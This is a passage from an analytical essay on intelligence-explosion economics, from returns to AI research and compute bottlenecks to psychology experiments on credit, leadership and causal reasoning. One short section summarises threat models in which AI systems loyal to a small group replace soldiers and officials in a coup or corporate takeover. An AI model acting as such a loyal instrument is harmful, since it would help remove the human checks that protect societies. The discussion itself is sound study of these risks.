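In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that, at those values, full automation of AI research would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it down. Their coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another estimate of the ratio, from computer chess, is 0.83. All these estimates come from periods when humans did nearly all the research, and nobody knows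 whether they will hold when AI does it.

The simple model also treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks with no extra researchers. Growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

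Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 (plausible range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs together.

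These ratios don't directly show whether one project would outgrow the others, because several companies could have the same ratio. Suppose two companies follow Forethought's explosive example and one starts two months late. The leader is one doubling ahead when it completes its first doubling and three ahead when it completes its fifth, about four months later. Its software is then eight times as efficient as its rival's. In the fizzling example, the rival also stays two months behind, but the delay matters less and less as the doublings get longer. Ord also thinks that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. But these calculations assume that the rival copies nothing. Hanson expected leaks and trade to narrow such gaps, and λ/β doesn't measure how quickly either would happen.

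### What the loop needs from outside

Holding the number of computers fixed lets researchers ask whether software alone could produce an explosion, but the company still depends on others. It must already have bought its chips, and someone must keep supplying electricity and repairing the machines. Forethought assumes that the company needs nothing *more* from its suppliers for a while, which is a weaker assumption than self-sufficiency.

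An explosion is harder to reach if physical inputs don't grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accounts for this by splitting research effort into thinking, with an exponent of 0.7, and physical labor and equipment, with an exponent of 0.3. It bases the 0.7 on labor's share of research and development spending. If AI multiplies the thinking while the physical inputs stay fixed, the growth rate becomes A^(0.7λ − β), and growth speeds up only if λ/β exceeds about 1.43. An estimate of 1.2 then implies that growth slows, while one of 1.9 still implies an explosion. Someone who leaves out the physical inputs could therefore predict an explosion where the fuller model predicts none, which is the sort of mistake Hanson had in mind.

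For AI companies, the most important physical input may be computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers could replace it with more thinking, using data on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so extra thinking could largely make up for a shortage. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, which implies that extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

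With the higher elasticity, an explosion still depends on λ/β, but with the lower one, it happens only if ideas become *easier* to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. By another estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The exact share wouldn't affect their result if it had stayed constant, but the estimates differ so much that it is hard to be confident it did.

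Another constraint is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, AI can improve very fast, but its capabilities can't approach infinity by a particular date, however large each improvement is. Training is probably the longest step. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, which is longer than the second and third doublings in Forethought's explosive example combined. Companies could instead keep improving a model they have already trained, or find ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much either would help.

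Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments. A company might therefore advance quickly in AI research but still have to wait for laboratory results to learn whether a medicine works.

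*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips and data, which make better AI. The loop can run inside a single company without much effect on the wider economy. It can speed up growth, but it also makes the company depend on customers and chipmakers, and for now mostly on outside investors, who fund much of what AI companies spend. This interdependence helps the leading company grow but also gives other people ways to slow it down.

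Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they take the return to research to be 1. They put the effect of software efficiency on capability at 6.5. For the feedback to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index must therefore increase research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimate that the increase has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work. They stress that the calculation is rough and that the 9 percent figure has been rising.

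Finally, a leading company may need permission from governments, which could require it to pause, admit outside inspectors or limit how fast its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. Anyone who includes these constraints in an equation has to guess what other people will do.

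### Positions in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, imagines a company called OpenBrain whose AI systems take over its research and become superhuman within months. The company still needs enormous data centers and the cooperation of the US government, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. Whitfill and Wu count the scenario among the influential essays that predict superintelligence through self-improvement. Its speed depends on AI replacing the researchers, not on the company becoming independent of the state or industry, so pointing out that no company can do without chips or electricity doesn't refute it on its own.

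Forethought argues in its work on software explosions that the leading company could keep improving its AI without new chips. In a separate paper from Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues consider what a small group would need to seize a country. Coup leaders have traditionally needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems loyal to a few people could do their work instead. The group would still need access to the most capable AI, and probably an existing position in a government or an AI company.

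Chan and colleagues share much of this concern. They argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else, and that automating state functions could reduce how many people must cooperate with a takeover. But they also say the spread of AI to other groups could preserve those checks, and that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. People who make the coup argument predict that a kind of dependence that has protected societies will shrink, which goes directly against Hanson's argument. To refute them, a critic would have to show that coup leaders would still need people whom AI couldn't replace, not just that companies have always needed suppliers.

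Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and the slower process in which organizations adopt those products and change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, whose full benefits came only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In their view, the leading company needs customers to reorganize and regulators to allow AI into high-risk areas such as medicine, and it can't speed up either very much by improving its model.

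Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a different argument against expecting research to be the main source of AI's value. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both describe AI's benefits largely in terms of faster research. It argues that research has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labor productivity. Besides reasoning, researchers also have to pursue goals over long periods, handle many kinds of information and keep track of a large project. Epoch AI therefore expects that by the time AI can completely replace researchers, it will also be able to do most other jobs, and that doing those jobs will create much more value than research.

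If Epoch AI is right, a company gets rich from AI by selling it to most of the economy, so it needs willing buyers almost everywhere. But the most valuable use of AI may not be the one that gives a small group the most power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities that improve AI itself from "broad" ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. A company whose AI improved this way might gain a large lead in, say, breaking into computer systems while most firms were still deciding whether to use its products. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI spreads slowly through hospitals while Chan and colleagues are also right that a small group could gain dangerous power.

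### Intuitions and parameters

Someone can expect a local takeoff without being biased. An engineer should expect the leader to pull away if they believe that λ/β is 1.9, that AI can plan experiments well enough to make up for scarce computing power, and that rivals will need a year to copy each advance. An economist who believes that λ/β is 0.8 and that rivals copy within weeks should expect rivals to keep up. The published estimates are consistent with either value of λ/β, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results don't settle whether better planning can make up for scarce computing power.

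Intuition can still affect which values seem plausible. During the debate, Hanson drew on research by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that people think more abstractly about distant events than near ones, relying more on general trends and paying less attention to feasibility. Hanson inferred that people picture the far future as a grand conflict and neglect the details. Yudkowsky objected that a bias towards one picture of the future doesn't make the opposite picture true. A person who thinks abstractly might also extrapolate the economy's steady past growth and overlook how an AI project could depart from that trend.

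Economists have tried to measure how quickly software improves and whether researchers can do without more computers. But none of the models above includes an estimate of how long a leading company could keep its advances secret, or how soon a supplier or government would intervene. These questions leave the most room for intuition, and for a *local* takeoff they matter as much as λ/β. Two people could accept every number in Tadepalli's paper and still disagree about whether one company or the whole industry would win.

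Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking people for their parameter estimates before their forecasts. They could ask how much harder each advance will be than the last, what share of the work outsiders will do and how soon rivals will catch up, then calculate the date each person's answers imply. If people's forecasts were consistently earlier than those dates, they would be making an error even if nobody knew the true values. If the forecasts matched the dates, the remaining disagreement would be about the parameter values.

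## Experiments on the credit given to leaders and individuals

People who guess how far one company will pull ahead of its rivals already have views about why earlier companies succeeded. If they credited a founder with what staff, suppliers or luck did, they may expect too much of the next founder. Psychologists call a judgment about who or what caused an outcome an attribution. They can check an attribution only if they know the real cause, and the easiest way to know it is to set the cause themselves in an experiment.

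### A game that large groups lose

*The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) used a weak-link game, in which a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Similarly, co-authors can't submit a report until the slowest of them has finished their section.

In the usual version of the game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will pick. Let k be the player's own number and m the lowest number anyone in the group picks. In the version that Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used, the player's payoff in dollars is

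0.20 + 0.20m − 0.10k.

If everyone picks 7, each player earns 90 cents. If everyone picks 1, each earns 30 cents. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody can earn more by picking a low number while the others pick high ones, so the players have no conflict of interest. They only need to trust each other to pick high numbers.

That trust is much harder to sustain in a large group. Suppose every other player will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then pays better on average only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that *all* the others will pick 7. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50 percent confident in one partner. In a group of ten, a player who is equally confident in each of the other nine, and thinks they choose independently, needs to be about 93 percent confident in each. At 90 percent, the chance that all nine pick 7 is only 39 percent.

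Weber collected results from several experiments with this kind of game. By the fifth round, the lowest choice was 7 in 86 percent of 37 pairs, but in only 18 percent of 27 groups of three. The lowest choice was 3 or lower in all ten groups of six, and 1 in all 14 groups of eight or more.

### The speech and the ratings

In the 2001 experiment, some participants played in small groups and others in large ones. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) gives the sizes as two and ten. After two or three rounds, the experimenters randomly picked one participant as leader. The leader gave a short speech, based on suggested content, urging everyone to make the choice best for the group.

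*The Economics of Effective Leadership* (Weber, 2015) reports that, over eight rounds, effort rose in both small and large groups after the speech, but in the long run the small groups succeeded and the large ones failed, as group size alone would have predicted. Participants rated their leader's ability from 1 (extremely poor) to 9 (extremely good) right after the speech and again at the end. The first ratings were about the same in small and large groups, but by the end leaders of small groups scored almost 1.5 points higher than leaders of large groups. In a second experiment, participants could pay a small amount to vote to replace their leader, and those in large groups did so more often.

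The experimenters chose leaders at random, so the leaders of small groups were no better on average than the leaders of large ones. The gap in the final ratings was therefore an error. Participants noticed whether their group succeeded, but credited or blamed the leader for an effect of group size.

The participants may still have reasoned sensibly, since someone who has played in only one group and doesn't know how much size matters could take failure as a sign that the speech was weak. In Funder's terms, this would be an error in the experiment caused by a habit that often works elsewhere. It would also be easy to correct, because a participant who had seen the results for pairs and for groups of ten would have less reason to blame the speaker.

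Participants gave leaders of pairs too much credit and leaders of large groups too much blame. They attributed to the leader a difference in results that came from how much the players depended on each other, so the experiment doesn't show that people always think too highly of leaders.

The votes are the experiment's closest measure of what participants predicted, because paying to replace a leader makes most sense for someone who expects the next one to do better. The next leader would still have to persuade the same nine people to trust each other. However, some participants may have paid just to punish the person they blamed, whatever they expected from a replacement.

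Voters seem to make similar errors outside the laboratory. Weber cites a study by the economist Justin Wolfers, who found that voters in American states reward and punish governors for changes in the price of oil, which affect a state's economy. The pay of oil company chief executives also varies with the oil price. Misplaced credit is fairly easy to identify in these cases because a governor, for example, has hardly any influence over the world price of oil.

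### Leaders who made a difference

Leaders can achieve much more in a weak-link game than the 2001 speakers did. Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014), in *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, had groups of five play employees who each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each hour cost a worker 5 points and paid a bonus of 6 points if everyone else worked it too. If all five worked 40 hours, each earned 240 points, compared with 200 if nobody worked. Someone who worked 40 hours while a colleague worked none earned zero.

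Working an extra hour was therefore worthwhile only for someone more than 83 percent sure that all four colleagues would match it. The experimenters had designed these conditions to make groups fail. After six rounds, some groups got a leader who could send them messages. In some groups the bonus also rose to 10 points, which lowered the threshold to 50 percent.

Messages from leaders raised effort more than the higher bonus did. Leaders elected by their group did better than randomly chosen ones because they sent more of the kinds of messages that helped people coordinate. Every group with both an elected leader and the higher bonus worked the full 40 hours for a long stretch. Groups tended to elect people who had worked harder earlier or answered more trivia questions correctly, but neither trait made a leader more effective.

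Other experiments had more mixed results. Cartwright and his coauthors let one player in each group of four choose first, in public. This helped a substantial number of groups, but most still did badly. Brandts and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 9 of 27 groups failed completely in the last five rounds even though a leader could send them messages. The economist Alan Blinder and his coauthor John Morgan had groups make simulated monetary policy decisions. Groups without a designated leader did as well as or better than groups with one.

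People can also recognize a good leader. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues (2024), leaders that independent raters judged better also tended to raise their group's output more. The illusion that Weber and colleagues found is therefore fairly narrow. People can learn how good a leader is from what the leader does, but they may then revise that judgment because of an outcome that had other causes.

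Weber's 2006 experiment adds another cause that an observer could easily miss. Five groups that started with twelve members all failed. Other groups started as pairs and added people gradually until they had twelve members. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several of these groups coordinated well, some of them on the highest number. When the newcomers hadn't seen the results, every group failed. Someone who met a successful group of twelve without knowing its history might credit the two founders' talent, when the group's slow growth and the newcomers' knowledge had made the difference. (Founders who deliberately grew their company this way would deserve some of that credit.)

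### The romance of leadership

The idea that people give leaders too much credit is older than the weak-link experiments. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich named it in *The Romance of Leadership* in 1985. They looked at how much attention the press and academics paid to leadership over time, and found more interest when performance was unusually good or bad. In three experiments, people also read short descriptions of a company's results and rated possible causes. They gave the leader more weight when performance had changed a lot, for better or worse, than when it had changed a little.

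These results don't show how much credit the leaders deserved, because an invented company's performance has no true cause to compare the ratings with. Someone reading about the company might also reasonably suppose that an extreme result has an unusual cause, such as a bold decision by its leaders. Newspapers may write about leaders in dramatic years simply because readers like stories about people.

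If people look for a powerful leader behind every big change in the past, they may also picture one behind radical change in the future. But participants in these experiments were given a result and asked to explain its cause. Someone who credits a leader with a large change won't necessarily expect the next leader to produce one.

In 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich tested whether people think better of a company when they believe its leader is responsible for its results. They gave 111 MBA students a fact sheet with a company's sales, profits and share prices. Each version of the sheet emphasized a different cause for the results, which was either the company's leadership, its employees, changes in the market or changes in regulation. Students whose version emphasized leadership thought the company was more profitable and less risky, though all the students saw the same figures.

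Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2023), in a paper also called *The Romance of Leadership*, tried to reproduce the 1987 finding in four studies, which taken together didn't support it. They calculated that they needed 376 participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and planned to recruit at least 400 for the first study. Two of the studies followed the original closely, using business students and a fact sheet about an invented drug company. The sheet was new because the original had never been published. The other two studies used people with a wider range of ages and work experience, included companies that failed as well as ones that succeeded, and also asked whether participants would invest in the company, work for it or buy from it.

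The failure casts doubt on the idea that people value a company more if its leader caused its success. It is weaker evidence about whether people overestimate what leaders cause, because the experimenters in these studies told participants the cause. The 2001 experiment, in which participants had to work out the cause themselves, doesn't depend on the 1987 result.

Hammond and colleagues also describe two studies that come closer to forecasting. Felfe and Petersen (2007) found that people with a strong general belief in leadership paid more attention to how likely a project's leader was to succeed, and looked favorably on a project with a promising leader even when the circumstances were bad. Herrmann and Felfe (2009) found that such effects persisted even when they told participants that the project's success didn't depend on the leader. Anyone who believed this should have ignored the leader,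 but participants may not have believed it, since in ordinary life a project's success usually depends at least a little on its leader.

### Individuals and groups across cultures

In *Culture and the Construal of Agency* (1999), Tanya Menon and colleagues tested an idea similar to Henrich's account of individualism. They compared how newspapers covered scandals in which a "rogue trader" lost a bank huge sums. American papers wrote more about the trader, while Japanese papers wrote more about the organization. They found a similar difference when they asked people in the United States and Hong Kong to explain events in short stories. The Americans were more likely to cite an individual's character, and the Hong Kong participants were more likely to cite the group's.

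*Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015), a broader review, reports that East Asians generally explain behavior by the situation more than Americans do. It isn't clear whether the two groups have different beliefs about how much situations matter or reason differently from the same facts. The review also concludes that neglect of the situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, is common but "far from inevitable" and sometimes justified. People may blame someone too much on purpose, because they would rather punish a wrongdoer too harshly than let one off.

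These findings partly support the individualism explanation, since they suggest that Americans are more inclined to credit a lone inventor, as Henrich would expect. But Hanson's claim is about groups, and Menon's Hong Kong participants were more inclined than Americans to explain events by a group's characteristics. People who think this way might easily believe that one company could transform society through its own brilliance. So if Vinding is right that individualism makes people expect one AI project to take over, that expectation should be strongest when they picture the project as one genius, and not necessarily stronger in the West than elsewhere when they picture a laboratory with thousands of employees.

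The comparisons also don't show which culture is closer to the truth. A trader can't lose a billion dollars unless a bank provides the money and fails to supervise him, so the trader and the bank were both necessary for the loss. An American newspaper that never mentioned the bank would be neglecting the trader's dependence on it, but if it only mentioned the bank less often than a Japanese paper did, its reporters might just have found the trader more interesting.

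Blame can also reflect a person's role more than their influence. In 2006, Yuriko Zemba and colleagues reported that Japanese participants were more willing than Americans to blame a leader who had not caused an organization's accident, because the leader represented the organization. Researchers studying whom people see as powerful therefore have to ask about causes separately from blame. They also have to test a questionnaire before using it to compare countries. The study *The Romance of Leadership Scale* tested one such questionnaire in several cultures and favored treating it as a measure of a single core belief, but the statistical results were ambiguous.

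### Judging one's own influence

People also misjudge how much they can achieve themselves, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. Chicago Booth's *Why Teams Overinflate Their Contributions* describes a contest in which teams of three or six squeezed handgrips as many times as they could in a minute. Afterwards, each person estimated their share of the team's work. The shares should have added up to 100 percent, but they came to about 104 percent in teams of three and nearly 114 percent in teams of six.

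That means the average member of a six-person team claimed about 19 percent of the work instead of 16.7 percent. The researchers think this happens because people notice their own work more easily than other people's, and a larger team has more work to overlook. Hanson described a similar error, but in judgments about a future company rather than about oneself. The 100 percent standard works here because each squeeze adds to the total. In a weak-link game, any one member can ruin the result for everyone, so each could truthfully say that the group would have failed without them.

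People can also overestimate their own influence when they vote. A single vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. If ten other people each vote for either side with equal probability, the chance of an exact tie is about 25 percent. With a hundred others it is about 8 percent, and with a million it is less than 0.1 percent. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* (2008), John Duffy and Margit Tavits studied this in the laboratory. Before deciding whether to pay the cost of voting, participants estimated the chance that their vote would be decisive, and they earned more if their estimates were accurate. Some learned from experience, but many continued to overestimate that chance substantially.

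People underestimate their influence, however, when they ask for help. In one experiment in Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake's *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, also published in 2008, participants guessed how many strangers they would have to approach to get a set number of questionnaires filled in, then went out and asked. They needed to approach only about half as many people as they had expected. Lake, who later published as Vanessa Bohns, has found the same error with many other requests. She and Flynn think that people asking for a favor concentrate on how much trouble it will cause and forget how awkward it is to say no. Bohns and colleagues later found that the error was larger in the United States than in China, even though Americans supposedly believe in heroic individuals.

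The voting and helping experiments are compatible. Voters who feel decisive overestimate the effect of one action among many, while people who dread asking for help underestimate how willing others are to cooperate. Someone who made both errors about a new company would give its staff too much credit and its partners too little. They would then picture the company as self-sufficient, as Hanson thinks futurists do, though the two errors might cancel out in a forecast of its progress. People may judge a company's influence differently from their own, however, because they feel embarrassed when they ask for help themselves but not when a company does.

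### From credit to forecasts

Most of these studies measure how people explain a result they have already seen, in groups of a dozen people or fewer. A forecaster has to say how much a company will achieve, and by when, before the result is known. Even when participants looked ahead, they predicted how a vote, a favor or a single project would turn out, not how long one group would need to change a society.

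Experimenters could narrow this gap with the weak-link game by taking leaders who had done well in pairs and putting each in charge of a new group of ten. Observers who had watched the pairs would predict the lowest number anyone in the new group would pick, and how many rounds the group would need to reach 7, if it ever did. If they predicted too high a number or too few rounds, they would be expecting the leader to succeed again without allowing for the extra people the leader now depended on. The experimenters could show half of the observers Weber's results for groups of different sizes before they predicted. If those observers predicted well, the others had probably just lacked the information. If they still expected too much, they would be ignoring dependence they knew about.

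Even this experiment would exaggerate how much most real groups depend on their members and suppliers. In the game, one player who picks 1 holds back everyone, whereas a company can often replace a slow employee or find another supplier. The game also has no outsiders, so it can't test how well people predict how a company's effects will spread through the rest of society.

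## Experiments on tracing effects through a connected system

A company's influence on a society depends partly on people it never deals with, such as its customers' customers and the rivals who copy it. Psychologists have mostly tested how well people follow such indirect effects in much simpler systems, such as a lake or a line of four beer sellers, where the right answer is easier to work out than in a whole economy.

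### More bass in a lake

Picture a lake where bass eat minnows, minnows eat water fleas and water fleas eat algae. Someone doubles the number of bass and keeps it at the new level. Let A, F, M and B be the numbers of algae, fleas, minnows and bass. A simple population model gives the other three species these percentage growth rates:

algae: r − cA − aF

fleas: eA − bM

minnows: fF − m − gB

The lowercase letters are constants. Algae grow at rate r when they have plenty of room, and more slowly when they crowd each other (cA) or fleas graze on them (aF). Fleas multiply faster when they find more algae, and in this model they die only when minnows eat them. Minnows multiply faster when they find more fleas, and die of natural causes (m) or when bass eat them (gB). A population settles where its growth rate is zero.

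Suppose bass at first cause half of all minnow deaths, and crowding and grazing slow the algae's growth equally. Doubling the bass raises the minnows' death rate by half, so the minnows can hold steady only with 50 percent more fleas to eat. With that many fleas, grazing uses up three quarters of the algae's growth rate r instead of half. That leaves a quarter for crowding, so the algae settle at half their old number. The fleas now find half as much food and can hold steady only if half as many minnows eat them, so the minnows also settle at half their old number. The algae are three steps from the bass but change by the same percentage as the minnows, which the bass eat.

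The pattern depends on the starting conditions. If grazing at first accounts for a third of what slows the algae, the minnows and algae fall by only 25 percent, while the fleas still rise by 50 percent. If it accounts for 60 percent, the minnows and algae fall by 75 percent. The change does not shrink steadily with distance from the bass in any of these cases.

In *Naive ecology*, White (1997) asked participants how different disturbances would affect the species in a simple food web. They consistently judged that a disturbance weakens as it spreads from its source, which White called the dissipation effect. For example, suppose something harms the minnows in a lake where minnows eat water fleas and the fleas eat algae. Someone with this tendency might say that the minnows will fall sharply, the fleas will rise a little and the algae will hardly change. White noted that real food webs don't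 typically behave this way.

The effect doesn't seem to come from how White presented the task. In *The dissipation effect* (White, 1999), it appeared whether or not participants had a diagram of the web, and whether they judged the change after one year or ten. In three further experiments, White also ruled out the explanation that people give smaller numbers for distant species because they feel less sure about them.

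The 1999 experiments also found that the effect was strongest for periods soon after the disturbance and didn't entirely disappear for periods long after it. The early judgments may be fairly accurate, because the change is at first smaller further from the bass. The minnows start to decline as soon as the bass arrive, the fleas multiply only as the minnows thin out, and the algae respond last. The mistake is to expect the same pattern once the lake has settled. Someone could make a similar mistake by judging a new technology from its first year, when it has mostly affected the people who bought it.

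White (2000), in *Naive analysis of food web dynamics*, looked more closely at which species people expect to change after a disturbance. People expected a species to change less if the route from the disturbance divided before reaching it. They expected more change in a species with only one connection to the rest of the web than in an equally distant species with several. White thinks people picture a disturbance as an influence that pushes through the system against resistance. But an effect in a food web doesn't have to weaken where its route divides, as a flow of water does when it splits between two pipes. If the algae halve in a lake where both fleas and snails eat them, the fleas and the snails each find half as much food. Knowledge isn't used up as it spreads either, so after a second hospital learns how to use a new medicine, a third can still learn just as much.

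Some weakening along a food chain may still be realistic. *Early Warning Signs*, by Grant, describes Peter Lake, where growing numbers of bass devastated the minnows, and the algae went through large swings before the food web settled into a new state. But most natural webs are more tangled. Polis and Strong (1996), in *Food Web Complexity and Community Dynamics*, argue that the many cross-connections in these webs spread the direct effects of feeding through the whole web instead of concentrating them on one level. *Propagation of permanent perturbations in food chains and food webs* examines another reason ecologists have given for expecting such cascades to fade, that a predator's intake may depend on the number of prey per predator. So a person who expects the algae to change less than the minnows will be right about some lakes, and would be biased only if they expected this too often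 or too strongly.

### Chains with a missing link

People sometimes accept each link in a causal chain but deny that the first event caused the last. In *Causal networks or causal islands?* (2015), Johnson and Ahn described short chains of everyday events and asked participants to rate how much the first event caused the second, the second caused the third, and the first caused the third. In one chain, Carl studied, learned the material and got a perfect score on a test. Participants rated all three relationships highly. In another, Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and had a dream. Participants agreed that the wine made Brad sleep and that sleeping made him dream, but not that the wine made him dream.

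*Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) reports that the individual links were equally strong in the two kinds of chain, which suggests that weak links don't explain this pattern. Weak links could otherwise have produced it even if people reasoned correctly. If wine sends Brad to sleep 70 percent of the time, and he dreams in 70 percent of his sleeps, a glass of wine leads to a dream only 49 percent of the time. The chains differed in how far people already thought of them as a unit, which Johnson and Ahn had measured in a preliminary experiment. They conclude that people store knowledge of mechanisms in separate pieces, which they don't automatically combine. People already think of studying and test scores together, but they store the link from wine to sleep separately from the link from sleep to dreams.

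The psychologists Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner had found something similar when they asked people how air temperature, evaporation and air pressure affect each other in a closed room containing a pan of water. Participants very often said that one quantity changes a second and the second changes a third, but that the first doesn't change the third. These answers are harder to excuse than the answer about Brad, because the three claims describe what would happen in the room and can't easily all be true.

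A low rating for Brad's wine might only mean that the wine seems a poor explanation of the dream. *Mediators or Alternative Explanations* (Nagel and Stephan, 2015) makes this point and tests it with 139 people in Britain. Participants saw records of a class in which, for example, girls got higher grades than boys in gymnastics. Some then learned that the girls were more agile, and still rated gender as crucial to the grades. Others learned that the teacher liked girls better, and lowered their ratings of gender. Yet both groups estimated equally well how often girls got high grades, so the ratings changed without a change in the estimates.

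In a second experiment, with 201 participants, a red light signalled some passengers to leave a fairground swing, and it came on more often for heavy passengers. A person's decision in the middle of the chain made the passengers' weight seem less relevant only if that person had broken a norm. Most of a company's effects on society pass through other people's decisions. If a hospital used the company's software to cheat its patients, observers might therefore blame the hospital and overlook the company, even if they could have predicted the cheating.

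In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, November 2026), participants gave more of the responsibility to the person who acted last. In one of the four studies, 90 people read about Adam, who gave Ben instructions for an attack that killed a woman. Asked to divide 100 points between the two men for causing the death, they gave Ben 58.4 and Adam 41.6. In another study, participants saw both men as less of a cause when a third, more direct cause came after them. Yet Ben said he wouldn't have attacked without Adam's instructions, while Adam could perhaps have found someone else. If responsibility depends on whether the attack would have happened without each man, participants gave Adam too little weight. There was no correct division, however, and participants' judgments depended more on whether each man intended the harm than on how close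 he was to it.

People choosing between remedies also often prefer to treat a problem's symptoms rather than its earlier causes. In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, Müller (2026) asked people to judge ways of correcting problems with horses' hooves, a subject chosen because few would know it. Participants preferred remedies that only fixed the symptoms to lasting ones that acted earlier in the chain of causes. Step-by-step diagrams of how an early remedy worked made them a little less skeptical of it but didn't remove the preference.

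This preference can be sensible. If an early remedy has to work through five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, it succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Müller also cites several studies in which people chose to treat root causes instead, and one found that they did so more when they had long-term goals. Müller's results suggest that listing the connections may not be enough to make people take distant effects seriously. But Blenkinsop's explanation of Hanson's bias, that people simplify by leaving connections out, implies that such a list should help.

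Other experiments have found that people see too much connection. In *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, participants saw data in which A made B more likely and B made C more likely, but A did not make C more likely. They still tended to conclude that A did make C more likely. A shop owner would make this mistake by concluding that advertising increases sales because it brings in visitors and visitors buy things, when the visitors it brings in only look around.

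Participants in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* had to work out which quantities in a system affected which others. Adding a link that didn't exist accounted for 82 percent of their errors, compared with 59 percent expected by chance. They were especially likely to add a direct link between two quantities when the first affected the second only through a third. In those cases, they judged the direct link correctly 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing.

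These people were good at finding the links that existed, but they mistakenly added a direct link that bypassed the quantity in between. Someone making the same mistake about a company with a new medicine would know that the medicine reaches patients through doctors but believe that the company can also reach patients directly. They would expect the medicine to spread even if doctors refused to prescribe it, and so would underestimate how much the company depends on doctors. This is closer to Hanson's claim than anything in the food-web studies, although the experiment concerned abstract quantities, not organizations.

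### Four people selling beer

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published in a journal in 1989) made people part of a system, whereas people in the experiments so far judged one from outside. Four players form a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. An order takes at least three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in storage costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar a week. Every player stakes a dollar, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the other teams' stakes. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

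Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight from week five until the end of the game. This is the only disturbance, but players amplify it. The retailer runs low and orders extra, and each player further up the chain sees a bigger jump and orders more still. Sterman analyzed 11 games with 44 players, including MIT students and senior executives. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28, although customer orders had risen by only four. Warehouses that had been empty around week 20 were overflowing several weeks later.

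On average, teams paid ten times as much as a computer that followed a simple ordering rule with the same information. The rule was the best of its kind that Sterman found, and a more complex one might have cost even less. He excluded games whose records contained serious errors, and bad performances were slightly more likely to have such errors, so typical players probably do a little worse than these teams did.

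The players' mistake was mostly about beer they had already ordered. Sterman found that this formula explained about 70 percent of the variation in their orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

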